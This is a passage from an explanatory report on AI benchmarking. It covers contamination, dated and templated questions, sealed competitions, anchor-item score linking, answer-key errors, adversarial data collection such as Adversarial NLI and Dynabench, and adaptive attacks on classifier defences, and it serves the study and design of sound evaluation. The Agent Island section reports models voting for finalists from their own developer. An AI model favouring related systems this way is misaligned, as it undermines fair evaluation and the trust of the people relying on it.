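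The choice of judge mattered a great deal, but the experiment does not show which judge was biased. The reported "self-bias" figures, 12.9% for GPT-4o and 10.5% for Claude, both come from the same 93 prompts, the net number on which the judges differed, divided by different totals. Claude may have favoured its own style, or the model it taught may have been better and GPT-4o may have underrated it. The experiment also does not show how human annotators would behave, because both judges were language models. Bansal and Maini want evaluators to publish their financial ties to the companies they rank, which seems reasonable whatever the size of the effect.

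### Questions newer than the training data

A model cannot have trained on a question written after its developers collected the training data. LiveBench draws new questions from sources such as recent news articles and research papers, and withholds the newest ones. LiveCodeBench records the publication date of each programming problem it collects. MathArena runs models on mathematics competitions soon after they take place.

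Dates also help to expose contamination in older items. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues cite a case in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from the programming site Codeforces and none of ten recent ones. If all twenty had been equally hard for GPT-4, its ten successes would all have fallen among the older problems only about once in 185,000 times. Chance is therefore an implausible explanation, but the recent problems might have been harder.

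A second model with an earlier cut-off can separate the two. Suppose that two models take the same dated test, with these invented results:

| Training data ends | Items from January to June | Items from July to December | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | 70% | 50% | 20 points |
| The previous December | 55% | 45% | 10 points |

Every item is new to the model whose training data ends in December, so its 10-point drop measures how much harder the later items are. The other model's score drops 20 points. If the later items are harder by about the same amount for both models, the extra 10-point drop probably comes from the other model's exposure to the earlier items.

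LiveCodeBench (Jain et al., 2024) found that DeepSeek's programming models did much worse on LeetCode problems published after August 2023 than on earlier ones. The MathArena team used human contestants' results to control for difficulty and reported strong signs that models had trained on the 2024 AIME, an American school competition.

However, a recent question is not necessarily original. Some problems in the 2025 AIME closely resembled problems that were already online. A yearly contest also keeps the same format, so developers can still prepare their models for it. And companies release models so often that a test soon predates the newest ones. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5.2 a month after GPT-5.1.

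To keep up with that pace, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) automated the writing of questions in *Can Large Language Models Derive New Knowledge?* Every month their software collects the abstracts of biology papers that leading journals published after a model's release. Language models turn each abstract into a question and answer about the finding, then filter out unclear or trivial pairs. Three biologists checked 200 pairs and largely agreed with the automatic ratings. But biologists often post a draft online months before a journal publishes it, so a "new" finding may already be in the training data.

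Questions about future events avoid this problem because no training data can contain the answers. ForecastBench tests models on such questions. The organisers have to wait for the results, though, and they need many questions because a poor forecaster can be lucky. An agent with web access can also copy the odds from a betting market, which would show only that it can find a good forecast.

### Questions generated from templates

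A template replaces the details of a question with variables, as in "A farmer fills $x$ boxes with $y$ eggs each and sells $z$ eggs. How many are left?" A program can turn this into many different problems by choosing new numbers, keeping $z$ no greater than $xy$, and calculating the answer as $xy - z$. Memorising the answer to one version doesn't help with the others, and anyone can produce a fresh test in seconds.

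In 2024 Iman Mirzadeh and co-authors, mostly at Apple, created GSM-Symbolic by turning 100 GSM8K questions into templates and generating 50 versions of each. Every model they tested did worse when only the numbers changed. When they added an irrelevant detail, such as the fact that five of the kiwis picked were smaller than average, scores fell by up to 65%. They concluded that language models imitate the reasoning steps in their training data and do not really reason.

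That conclusion no longer holds up well, though the method is still sound. In the 2025 comparison of GSM8K questions with altered versions, GPT-4o did almost as well on the altered questions as on the originals, while a small Google model did not. Later models have solved problems that had no known answer to imitate. Epoch AI records that OpenAI released more than 700 mathematical proofs in October 2026, which settled many open problems at once. The early results still show that testing with a fixed set of numbers can overstate a model's ability. The size of this effect depends on the model and on the numbers, since a template that happens to produce larger numbers makes a harder test.

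Templates don't prevent developers from training a model for the test. A developer who has or can guess a template can generate a million training examples as easily as the evaluator generates a test. A model trained this way might become very good at the kinds of problem the templates cover without improving at any others. A mistake in a template also appears in every question generated from it.

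### One-time competitions

If tests become less secret with use, an organiser can choose to use each one only once. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, 2025) proposes a strict rule that a test should be treated as leaked as soon as anyone shares it online or sends it over the internet to a model. Under this rule, SEAL's questions and ARC's semi-private puzzles count as leaked once they have been sent to the first commercial model. The solution is to test every system on the new task at the same time, on the organiser's own computers and without a network connection.

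The safest competitions score entries against answers that nobody had when the entries were submitted. In the protein competition CAFA 5, 1,625 teams predicted protein functions that laboratories had not yet determined, and the organisers scored the predictions months later against newly published results. For the Konwinski Prize, organisers froze the submitted programming systems for three months and then tested them on bug reports filed during that time. Both designs block contamination and prevent contestants from tuning their final entries to the scored items.

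Organisers can still give answers away by accident. In a Kaggle competition to find artificial signals in radio telescope data, the organisers injected the signals using less precise arithmetic than the background used. This shifted the averages very slightly, but enough for a program to pick out the files with signals. The organisers also processed the files in order of their labels without resetting the timestamps, so the timestamps could reveal the labels too. Sculley and colleagues list many such mistakes by careful teams, and argue that competitions at least have thousands of contestants looking for them.

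Ten of the paper's eleven authors work for Kaggle, and the eleventh did this work there, so they have an interest in the conclusion. Kaggle belongs to Google, whose own models compete with others that would be ranked in such contests. An offline contest also requires a copy of each system. Companies that sell access to their best models rarely share the weights, so such a contest mostly compares models that anyone can download. Its ranking covers only one task on one date.

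### Supervised examinations and unlearnable data

In *Benchmarking is Broken*, Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025) propose turning the one-off competition into a permanent institution modelled on human examinations such as the SAT, the American university entrance test. In their prototype, PeerBench, a network of reviewers writes secret questions, every model runs in the same sealed environment, and the organisers replace a fixed fraction of the questions each round. Reviewers whose questions turn out to be poor or dishonest lose influence over the scores.

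The scheme relies on a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file. Any change to the file produces a completely different code. Before the test, reviewers publish the hashes of the questions and answers. Afterwards they reveal a random selection, and anyone can recompute the codes to check that nobody swapped a question or changed an answer once the results were known. A matching hash does not show that the question was secret or good. PeerBench also has the same problem as a sealed competition, because a company must either hand over its model or receive the questions.

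Al-Lawati and colleagues propose instead to publish test questions in a form that models can answer but cannot usefully train on. When a language model reads a question, each of its layers computes numbers called keys and values for every token, which the model uses to write its answer. The organisers would publish these keys and values, along with one further set of internal numbers for the last token, but not the text, which ordinary training requires. Since only the "anchor" model that produced the numbers can use them directly, evaluators would convert them mathematically for other models.

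If it worked, this would combine open access with protection from contamination, but as described it has a serious weakness. In many current designs, a value in the first layer depends only on a single token. Anyone with a copy of the anchor model could compute the first-layer value for each token in its vocabulary, match the results against the published numbers, and recover the question. The organisers can't omit that layer, because the model needs it to answer. A model could also get a low score because the translation was poor.

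### Linking one round to the next

Renewing a test makes its scores hard to compare over time. If this year's best model scores 66% and last year's scored 70%, the new model may be worse or the new questions harder. Wohnig and colleagues suggest that old scores could be lowered as they age, but that would reduce a model's score whether or not it would do worse on the new test. The cleanest solution is to run the old model on the new questions. If its owner has withdrawn it, organisers can use a method from human examinations and include some of the same questions, called anchor items, in both rounds.

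Suppose that each round has 600 new questions and the same 400 anchors. Model A took the first round and model B the second:

| | Model A, round 1 | Model B, round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| New questions | 70% | 66% |
| Anchors | 60% | 70% |

On the new questions B looks worse, but it did better on the only questions that both models answered. To put the scores on one scale, assume that a model of ability $\theta$ answers a question of difficulty $b$ correctly with probability $p$, where

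$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \theta - b$$

This is the Rasch model from educational testing. For simplicity, treat the questions within each group as equally difficult. The calculation then has three steps:

1. On the anchors, $\ln(0.7/0.3) - \ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.847 - 0.405 = 0.442$, so B is 0.442 units more able than A.
2. On the new questions of round 1, A's score of 70% corresponds to 0.847. B would therefore have reached $0.847 + 0.442 = 1.289$.
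3. Converting back, $1/(1+e^{-1.289}) = 0.78$.

B would have scored about 78% on the round that A took, so B is the better model and the second round was harder. The 95% interval for this estimate is about 73% to 83%, counting only chance variation in the anchor scores. With only 40 anchors, the interval would be 59% to 90%, too wide to show which model is better.

Now suppose that B is exactly as able as A, but that 100 of the 400 anchors leaked into its training data after the first round. B gets all 100 right and 60% of the other 300, for a total of 280 out of 400, or 70%. The organiser sees the same table as before and credits B with 78% when the right figure is 70%.

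The error also spreads to models that never saw the leaked questions. The inflated anchor score makes the second round look harder than it was. If the organiser uses B's results to convert every score from that round, a model C that got 50% of the new questions right will receive 65% instead of 55%.

Model C's scores can also reveal the problem. C would score about 44% on the anchors, lower than on the new questions, whereas B scored higher on the anchors. An organiser who sees such a reversal should suspect the anchors, look for the ones on which B did surprisingly well, and recalculate without them. The reversal would not appear if every model in the second round had trained on the leaked anchors. Organisers send out anchors more often than any other questions, even though anchors most need to stay secret.

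### Errors in new questions

New questions have had less checking than old ones. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that a new version, released on June 12, addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch corrected 135 and removed 12, which left 338 of the original 350.

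The errors limited how high a model could score on the old version. In the hardest group, Tier 4, Epoch corrected or removed 19 of 50 problems. If the old key marked every right answer to those problems wrong, a model that solved all 50 would have scored 62%. In the other three tiers, the maximum would have been 57%. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a consultancy's blog post, puts GPT-5.5's Tier 4 score at about 35% before the correction and 72.5% after it. A model that solves 72.5% of the sound problems would be expected to score about 45% on the old version, so the errors could explain most of the rise. With so few problems, chance could account for the rest. According to the post, the order of the models stayed much the same.

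If a model gives the same wrong answer as a faulty answer key, it has probably seen the key, but a model that solves the problem correctly is marked wrong. For example, Epoch found a mistake in the wording of one public problem, and several models had been giving the correct answer to the problem as worded.

### Secrecy and outside checking

Epoch took about a year and a half to find most of the errors in a benchmark that hundreds of mathematicians would have gladly checked if they had been allowed to see it. Truong and colleagues propose to divide a benchmark into its content, which organisers should hide, and its design, which they should publish. The content includes the questions, answers and scoring thresholds. The design covers what the test is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so. The SAT works roughly this way. Its owner keeps the current questions secret but publishes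 detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades.

The division would help a buyer judge whether a test is relevant, but it would not have exposed FrontierMath's errors, which were in the content. Outsiders need to see questions to find such errors, and the safest to show them are questions the organiser no longer uses. PeerBench would publish its retired questions for this reason. ARC Prize has a panel of outside academics, but they review its policies, not each result.

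Leaderboards could also include an audit trail, a permanent record of how each score was produced. PeerBench's signed logs and published hashes are a version of this. A useful record would list who paid for the test, who had seen which questions and when, how often each developer had been tested, what settings the evaluator used, and every later change to a question or score. If FrontierMath had included one in December 2024, readers of the o3 announcement would have known that OpenAI had access to most of the solutions.

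Epoch now publishes much of this information in its notes, including OpenAI's funding and xAI's payment for a test of Grok 4. It reports that it gave models ten times as many tokens from November 2025, which makes earlier scores hard to compare with later ones. It also reports that 10 of Gemini 3 Pro's 290 answers counted as wrong only because the connection to Google's servers kept failing. Readers can use these notes to decide how much to discount a score, but the notes cannot prove that a company kept its promise not to train on the questions.

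Organisers may not need to keep a test secret if a computer can check the answers. In September 2026 Epoch AI launched a benchmark of 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Its *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* explains that the problems are stated in Lean, a language in which software can verify every step of a proof, so anyone can inspect the test and there is no answer key to leak. The test could still contain errors, because an AI translated 18 of the statements into Lean and a mistranslated problem might be easier than the original. A problem also stops being protected against copying once somebody publishes a proof, as happened to many of them when OpenAI released its results the following month.

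## Adversarial testing in rounds

Even a secret test covers only the weaknesses its writers thought to look for. In adversarial data collection, the writers question a current model, called the target model, as they work, try to make it fail and keep the items it gets wrong. The organisers then train a stronger model on the new items, make it the next target and start again.

### One item from start to finish

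*Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) applied this method to natural language inference, the task of labelling the relation between a premise and a hypothesis as entailment, contradiction or neutral. In the second round, an online worker received the label "contradiction" and an encyclopedia passage about melee weapons, which people use in hand-to-hand combat, "by contrast with ranged weapons". The worker had to write a sentence that contradicted the passage but that the target model would mislabel.

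1. The writer submitted "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat."
2. The target model answered "entailment", so it was apparently fooled. If it had been right, the writer would have seen the probability it gave each label and could have tried again, up to ten times in all.
3. The writer explained the answer: melee weapons are good for hand-to-hand combat but not for ranged combat.
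4. Two other people checked the label. One chose "contradiction" and the other "neutral", so a third person broke the tie and sided with the writer. If the checkers had not settled on a label, the team would have discarded the item.
5. The item went into the development set, which researchers use to compare versions of a model before the final test.
6. The team trained the next target on about 45,000 other items from the same round, including many that the old target had got right, and the third round began.

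The sentence takes most of its words from the passage, so a model that relied on word overlap, the shortcut HANS exposed, would have labeled it an entailment. The overlap may have fooled the target model, though nobody tested this for the individual item.

### The argument for rounds

A fixed test can miss a serious weakness because few of its items expose it, as MultiNLI missed the word-overlap shortcut. A writer who notices the weakness can produce as many counterexamples as the organisers will pay for.

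Those counterexamples also make the shortcut less useful to the next model. In MultiNLI's training data, the shortcut is right for 2,158 of the 2,419 pairs it applies to, or 89%. If writers added 2,000 counterexamples, it would be right for 2,158 of 4,419, or 49%, and a model would gain little by learning it. A model that still used it would fail on the new test set.

Rounds are also meant to delay saturation, the point at which the best systems score so close to the maximum that a benchmark can't distinguish between them. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, give the example of GLUE, a collection of language tasks that its builders thought was "beyond the capability of current transfer learning methods" but that saturated within a year. When models master one adversarial round, the organisers can collect another against the new best model.

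The writers' success rate is itself a measure of the target:

$$\text{verified error rate} = \frac{\text{items that fooled the target and passed the check}}{\text{all items written}}$$

A better model should have a lower rate only if the writers are equally skilled and the passages equally difficult. If its testers paid more to hire better writers, its rate could be higher than a weaker model's.

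### Three rounds of Adversarial NLI

The first target was BERT, trained on the older benchmarks SNLI and MultiNLI. The next two were versions of RoBERTa, a stronger model of the same kind, trained on those benchmarks, a fact-checking dataset and the items from earlier rounds. For these rounds, Nie and colleagues trained several copies and picked one at random for each attempt, so that writers could not exploit one copy's quirks. The passages in the first two rounds came from Wikipedia, and the third round added news, fiction, court transcripts and how-to guides.

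| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target model | BERT | RoBERTa | RoBERTa |
| Items collected | about 19,000 | about 47,000 | about 103,000 |
| Verified error rate | 18.3% | 8.1% | 8.6% |
| Average tries per passage | 3.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Target's score on the round's test | 0% | 19.3% | 20.4% |
| RoBERTa after training on all rounds | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% |
| XLNet after training on all rounds | 67.6% | 50.7% | 48.3% |

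Writers produced five or six items for each verified error in the first round and about twelve in the second. The error rate rose slightly in round 3 because of the new kinds of text. On Wikipedia passages alone, it fell again, to 6.9%. The checking mattered because people confirmed only about half of the target's apparent errors in the last two rounds.

RoBERTa's scores show how much the older tests had missed. Before training on any of the new items, the model scored 92.7% on SNLI but only 24.2% on the round 2 test and 22.4% on round 3, where guessing would give 33%. Training on all three rounds doubled those two scores and left its SNLI score almost unchanged. This suggests that it learned something from the new items that SNLI did not test.

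The targets' own scores are much weaker evidence of difficulty. BERT got 0% on the first test because the test contained only items it had failed. XLNet, which has a different design and was never a target, scored only 2 to 4 points higher than RoBERTa on the last two rounds after the same training, so the writers had mostly found items that were hard for other models too.

They had also removed the old clues but left new ones. A version of RoBERTa that saw only the hypotheses, and was trained on SNLI and MultiNLI, scored 71.8% on SNLI but no better than guessing on any of the adversarial tests. When Nie and colleagues added the adversarial items to its training data, it scored 49.7%, 46.3% and 42.8% on the three tests. In rounds 2 and 3, the full model, which also read the premise, was only about 2 points better. Nie and colleagues conclude that these tests were extremely hard, but the small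 gap also means that much of what RoBERTa gained over guessing could have come from habits in how people wrote the hypotheses.

The third round has remained difficult in published results. *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) tested six models from Meta and Mistral that had not been fine-tuned as assistants, and none scored above 70% on it. *The ROI of Small Examples* (Perez, Gabín and Parapar, 2026) tested six small and medium-sized open models with various example items in the prompt, and their best macro-F1 scores ranged from 50 to 67 out of 100. However, neither study included a leading commercial model. Madaan and colleagues note that GPT-3 was the only major language model whose developers had reported a score on such a test at launch. The third round may therefore have outlasted GLUE partly because developers of the best models stopped reporting scores on it.

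### What became of Dynabench

Facebook's AI researchers tried to make the procedure permanent. In 2020, according to Facebook AI's *Dynaboard* (2021), they released Dynabench, a website where people tried to fool current models and saw the models' answers immediately. It began with four tasks: natural language inference, question answering, judging whether a text is positive or negative, and detecting hate speech.

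The hate-speech project came closest to the full cycle. It employed trained analysts instead of crowd workers. They wrote about 41,000 items over four rounds, and the team retrained the target model after each round. The model's error rate fell even as the items became harder. The final model also scored 94% on HateCheck, a separate set of diagnostic tests, so its improvement was not limited to the analysts' items.

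Kiela and colleagues report a verified error rate of 44% for hate speech and between 33% and 35% for each of the other tasks. The 33% for natural language inference is hard to reconcile with the overall rate of 9.5% in the original Adversarial NLI paper, which describes almost all of the same items. Kiela and colleagues put the cost of writing and checking an Adversarial NLI item at about $1, compared with $0.50 for SNLI and $0.64 for MultiNLI. They expected costs to rise as models became harder to fool, but hoped the tests would last long enough to justify the expense.

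Dynabench grew for a while. *Dynatask* (2022) introduced software for setting up new tasks on the platform. MLCommons, an engineering consortium that took over Dynabench's development, counted more than 1,800 registered users and 500,000 contributed examples. But other researchers increasingly used the platform to host ordinary competitions. Google Research's *Data-centric ML benchmarking* describes how it hosted the leaderboards for DataPerf, a contest in choosing and cleaning data. The organisers of BabyLM, a contest in training models on small amounts of text, chose Dynabench because it could accept entries after the deadline, according to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025).

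MLCommons later combined Dynabench and DataPerf in a single working group. The group's page, *Data-centric ML*, still lists adversarial collection as a main interest and finding a sustainable source of funding as a goal. *Benchmarking is Broken*, the paper that proposed PeerBench, attributes Dynabench's limited reach to its centralised infrastructure and the difficulty of scaling up annotation. Dynabench showed that the cycle could work, but it did not become the usual way to compare language models.

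### SWAG and HellaSwag

Adversarial filtering is cheaper because software, not a human writer, searches for the difficult items. In 2018 Rowan Zellers and co-authors used it to build SWAG, a set of 113,000 multiple-choice questions about what happens next in a described scene. People wrote the correct endings, and a language model generated many wrong ones. The researchers trained classifiers to pick out the correct ending, replaced the wrong endings that were easy to spot, and repeated the process until the classifiers struggled.

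People answered 88% of the questions in SWAG correctly, while the best system at publication scored about 59%. Within months, BERT reached 86%. The survey *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (2021) gives SWAG as an example of how using a model to select items can tie a dataset to that model's weaknesses.

The builders responded in 2019 with HellaSwag, which was in effect a second round. They used a stronger text generator to write the wrong endings and BERT to filter them. People scored over 95% on the new test, but BERT scored below 50%, even after training on HellaSwag items. By 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 had reached 95%. The second round therefore lasted about four years, compared with months for the first, although much of the difference probably comes from how soon a stronger kind of model happened to appear.

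### Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of 2,500 expert-written questions in dozens of subjects, organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI. Before accepting a question, the organisers tested it on several leading models. A question with a short written answer passed only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could pass even if one model got it right, since that model might have guessed. Graduate-level reviewers checked the remaining questions, and then the organisers and other experts checked them again.

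In the first results, from January 2025, GPT-4o scored about 3% and no model reached 10%. The scores of models used to filter questions are hard to interpret, because the organisers had rejected most of the questions those models could answer. DeepSeek-R1 came out too late to be used as a filter and still scored only about 9%, which is better evidence that the questions were hard.

Scores then rose quickly. Google reported 37.5% for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and 48.4% for Gemini 3 Deep Think in February 2026, both without tools such as web search. The best models of December 2026 probably score higher. In *Intelligence Benchmarking*, its guide to how it tests models, the company Artificial Analysis now lists the full exam as a legacy test and uses a set called HLE-Diamond in its main index.

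Errors in the answer key make high scores hard to interpret. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a close review of 99 of the exam's physics questions, 16 of which had reference answers that were incorrect or physically impossible. The filter probably raised the error rate, because a model that answers correctly appears to fail if the key is wrong. The organisers logged about 70,000 attempted questions, and the models failed about 13,000 of them. If 2% of the attempts had wrong keys and all of those got through, they would make up 11% of the questions that went on to human review.

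Filtering out questions that a model solves also puts that model at a disadvantage. *FrontierScience* (2026) presents a set of expert-level science questions. Its creators discarded some tasks that OpenAI's internal models had solved, so they expect the test to underrate those models relative to others.

A benchmark can also be built from questions that people find simple. For *Humanity’s First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) chose ones that it would be surprising for a leading model to fail, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They wrote variants of each question, for a total of 544 prompts in groups of four. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single attempt, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and related prompts. Nearly three quarters of the wrong answers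 given by the 18 models tested involved visual perception. Even in November 2026, people could find simple questions that the best models sometimes got wrong.

### Items written by models

Software can take over the writing as well as the filtering. In Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026), in *SSP-Bench*, a language model writes new items for tests of safety, security and privacy. For most of the tests, the process has four steps:

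1. The software retrieves source material, such as a Wikipedia page or a report of a real incident involving AI.
2. The language model writes items based on it. Automatic checks remove any that are off-topic, badly written or not supported by the source.
3. A panel of small models tries the items, and their results tell the writing model which topics and levels of difficulty need more items.
4. A second panel answers all the remaining items, and a program chooses the final test.

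Neither panel includes the models that the test will rank, so the selection does not directly target them. The labels depend on the outside sources, so the panels do not decide what counts as correct.

The program in the last step weighs each item's difficulty, its difference from the other items and from existing tests, and, most heavily, its separability. If a share $p$ of the models succeed on an item, its separability is $p(1-p)$. This is highest, at 0.25, when half of them succeed, and falls to 0.09 when one in ten does. An exam question that every model failed would pass the filter of Humanity's Last Exam, but its separability would be zero because it gives no information about which model is better.

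Deniz and colleagues compared model rankings on their new safety items with rankings on nine existing tests combined, and found almost no relation (Kendall's tau of −0.016). Most of the disagreement came from two of the nine tests, which measured whether models' output contained harmful language, while the other seven measured whether models refuse harmful requests. With those two left out, tau rose to 0.670, so the first result doesn't show that the old scores were worthless. The new items did separate the models in Google's Gemma 3 family more than the existing tests had. The smallest model behaved safely on 93.8% of the new items and the largest on 85.5%, while scores within the family differed by only 1.1 points on the existing tests.

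A benchmark's answers may also need updating. *DeepFact* (2026), a benchmark for checking facts in long research reports, has people and software repeatedly audit and correct its answer key.

### Games between models

In a game, the difficulty comes from the opponents. In *Agent Island*, Murphy (2026) had language models play a game based on the television programme Survivor. Seven models play under anonymous names. In each of five rounds, they talk in private, argue publicly to stay in the game, and vote one player out. The five eliminated players then choose the winner from the last two, so a player who betrays others to stay in the game may lose their votes at the end.

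The scoring extends the Bradley–Terry formula behind Arena's ratings to games with more than two players. Each model $i$ has a skill $\lambda_i$, and in a game with players $\mathcal{I}$,

$$P(i \text{ wins}) = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_{j\in\mathcal{I}}\lambda_j}$$

After 999 games among 49 models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 led with an estimated skill of 5.64, ahead of GPT-5.2 with 3.10. The formula gives GPT-5.5 a 48% chance of winning against six opponents with a skill of 1, compared with 14% for a player whose skill is also 1. GPT-5.5 won 68 of its 152 games, or 45%.

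Murphy argues that such a benchmark is unlikely to saturate, because a new model can always beat the current leader, and that contamination matters less because opponents adapt. Both points are reasonable, although Murphy concedes that scores would stop being informative if new models stopped improving at the game. Scores are also relative, so they would not change if every player improved equally. The organiser therefore has to keep older models in the games to measure progress.

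Models were also 8.3 percentage points more likely to vote for a finalist from their own developer, and for OpenAI's finalists the effect was 15.7 points. This result casts doubt on the formula's assumption that a model's skill does not depend on its opponents. The bias probably does not explain GPT-5.5's lead, since other OpenAI models could benefit from it too and still finished well behind. But the game mainly tests persuasion and strategy, so a win is weak evidence of other abilities.

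### Attacks on image-classifier defences

The strongest precedent for adaptive testing comes from computer security research on image classifiers. An attacker can make a classifier misidentify a picture it had recognised, using changes too small for people to notice. Researchers have published many defences, usually with evidence that they stop known attacks. Those attacks are in effect a fixed test, and a defence can pass by blocking only them.

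In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference and designed new attacks for them. They defeated six completely and one partly. Researchers who proposed later defences knew about this result, and many tried to test their own work with such adaptive attacks. In 2020 Florian Tramèr and co-authors studied 13 of these later defences from leading conferences and got around all of them. This shows that designers can try in good faith to attack their own system and still miss weaknesses that outsiders find. Tramèr and his co-authors chose the 13 as instructive examples, so the result does not mean that every published defence would fail.

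A fixed set of attacks can show that a defence is weak but can't show that it is strong. Someone other than the designers should attack the finished system, with full knowledge of how it works and freedom to change methods when one fails. This reasoning applies most directly to tests of safety and security, because a single reliable attack can refute a claim that a system is secure. A benchmark of ordinary ability measures average performance, so a few carefully chosen failures don't refute its result.

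## What adversarial rounds achieve and where they fail

Attackers may keep finding errors in a model for years, but training on those errors can stop improving the model much sooner. In *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022) prove that three rounds of adversarial data collection can greatly reduce the error rate, but that in the worst case later rounds barely reduce it further.

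### Why three rounds help

Their model starts from a distribution $D$ of all the cases a system should handle, each with one of two labels. For simplicity, suppose that the ordinary data collected at the start also comes from $D$. Each round then has three steps:

1. Developers train a classifier that gets at most a share $\epsilon$ of the current data wrong.
2. Annotators return a representative sample of all the cases in $D$ that the classifier gets wrong.
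3. The organisers mix the starting data and every batch of errors so far in equal parts, and developers train the next classifier on this mixture.

After the last round, the classifiers from all the rounds vote on each case. The model assumes unlimited data and annotators who never overlook a kind of error, so real projects will probably do worse.

If developers could train perfectly, no classifier would repeat an earlier one's mistake. No two would be wrong on the same case, and a vote of three would always be right. Imperfect training allows some repeats, but not many. Half of the second classifier's training data consists of the first one's errors. If it got more than $2\epsilon$ of those wrong, it would get more than $\epsilon$ of the whole mixture wrong, which the model rules out. For the same reason, it gets at most $2\epsilon$ of the starting data wrong. The third classifier trains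 on three equal parts, so its limit on each part is $3\epsilon$. The vote fails only where at least two classifiers are wrong together, so

$$\Pr(\text{vote wrong}) \le \underbrace{\epsilon\cdot 2\epsilon}_{\text{1st and 2nd}} + \underbrace{\epsilon\cdot 3\epsilon}_{\text{1st and 3rd}} + \underbrace{2\epsilon\cdot 3\epsilon}_{\text{2nd and 3rd}} = 11\epsilon^2$$

The gain comes from the classifiers' vote, whereas an ordinary leaderboard ranks single models. The third classifier alone may get up to $3\epsilon$ of all cases wrong.

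### Why more rounds may not

The proof that progress can stall constructs a sequence of classifiers that all miss the same case. For $\epsilon = 0.1$, the construction uses 800 equally likely cases. Each classifier gets 20 of them wrong, including one that every classifier misses and 19 that the others get right. Annotators report the shared case every time, but it makes up only 5% of each batch of errors, so the next classifier can miss it again and stay within its 10% error limit. After 20 rounds, each batch is a small enough part of the mixture that a new classifier can repeat all the errors of an old one. The vote never gets the shared case right, so its error rate never falls below 1 in 800, which is $\epsilon^2/8$.

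Shirali and colleagues also analyse a two-level design. The organisers run three rounds, combine the resulting models by majority vote, and treat the combination as a single model whose errors annotators then look for. They run three more rounds on data that includes those errors, then another three, and take a majority vote of the three combined models. The first combined model is wrong on a share of cases of order $\epsilon^2$, and the later ones repeat only a share of order $\epsilon$ of those errors. The final error is therefore of order $\epsilon^3$, and the researchers prove that this design can't guarantee a better order.

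| | One classifier | Vote of three | Two-level vote of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of the error | $\epsilon$ | $\epsilon^2$ | $\epsilon^3$ |
| $\epsilon$ = 0.1, ignoring constants | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| $\epsilon$ = 0.1, bound in the proof | 10% | 11% | 54% |
| $\epsilon$ = 0.01, bound in the proof | 1% | 0.11% | 0.054% |

Because of their constants, the theorems guarantee no improvement for classifiers with a 10% error rate. At a 1% error rate, three rounds give a ninefold improvement, and the six extra rounds of the two-level design only halve the bound again.

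### Random labels and simulated rounds

Adversarial rounds can also concentrate wrong labels, because a mislabelled case looks like a model error. Suppose that 5% of cases have random labels, perhaps because annotators disagree, and that $\epsilon$ is 1%. Any classifier gets about half of the randomly labelled cases wrong, or 2.5% of all cases, and its real mistakes on the other cases add at most another 1%. At least 2.5/3.5, or 71%, of the errors that annotators return therefore have random labels. The next round's data is half starting data and half errors, so at least 38% of it has random labels, up from 5%.

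Checking labels helps, but the checkers have to keep the share of bad labels well below the model's error rate, and that gets harder as models improve.

The stalling proof shows only that a bad sequence is possible. To see whether such sequences arise in practice, Shirali and colleagues simulated the rounds on CIFAR-10 and on 50,000 sentence pairs from SNLI. They kept only the items a base model had classified correctly, so a network of the same design could in principle get everything right. In each round they trained a new network and gave more weight to the items it got wrong. They repeated the process 100 times for CIFAR-10 and 50 times for SNLI.

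The vote's error rate levelled off above zero on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, the researchers measured how closely the first four rounds of each run resembled the bad sequence in the proof. The resemblance was closer when more of the errors that classifiers shared were also errors of the vote. This measure predicted the error rate at round 25 moderately well (a correlation of 0.46), while the vote's error rate at round four barely predicted it. The proof therefore seems to describe something that happens in practice, at least in very small networks with 40,000 to 120,000 weights. The simulations had no random labels, so they do not test that part of the theory, and nobody wrote new items.

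### Adversarial and ordinary training data compared

*On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which 741 online workers were shown the opening 100 words of Wikipedia articles and asked to write five questions about each passage. The researchers randomly assigned the workers to try to fool BERT, to try to fool a similar model called ELECTRA, or to write ordinary questions without seeing a model. Every worker earned $0.75 for five questions, and those with a target model could double that by fooling it every time. The study took seven months, cost about $50,000 and produced over 150,000 questions.

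For each passage on which someone had fooled BERT, the researchers took equal numbers of three kinds of question: ones that had fooled it, ones picked at random from all the attempts to fool it, and ordinary ones. This gave three training sets of about 11,300 questions on the same passages. They trained several models on each set and tested them on other datasets. These are RoBERTa's scores, as percentages of answers that matched the reference exactly:

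| Test | Trained on questions that fooled BERT | Trained on any attempts to fool BERT | Trained on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial questions aimed at RoBERTa | 21.9 | 21.3 | 12.8 |
| Adversarial questions aimed at BERT | 30.2 | 31.3 | 20.0 |
| DROP (number questions, also adversarial) | 34.1 | 38.1 | 24.4 |
| SQuAD (Wikipedia) | 60.0 | 65.4 | 66.4 |
| BioASQ (biomedical) | 35.6 | 40.4 | 41.3 |
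| NewsQA (news) | 33.8 | 39.5 | 44.0 |

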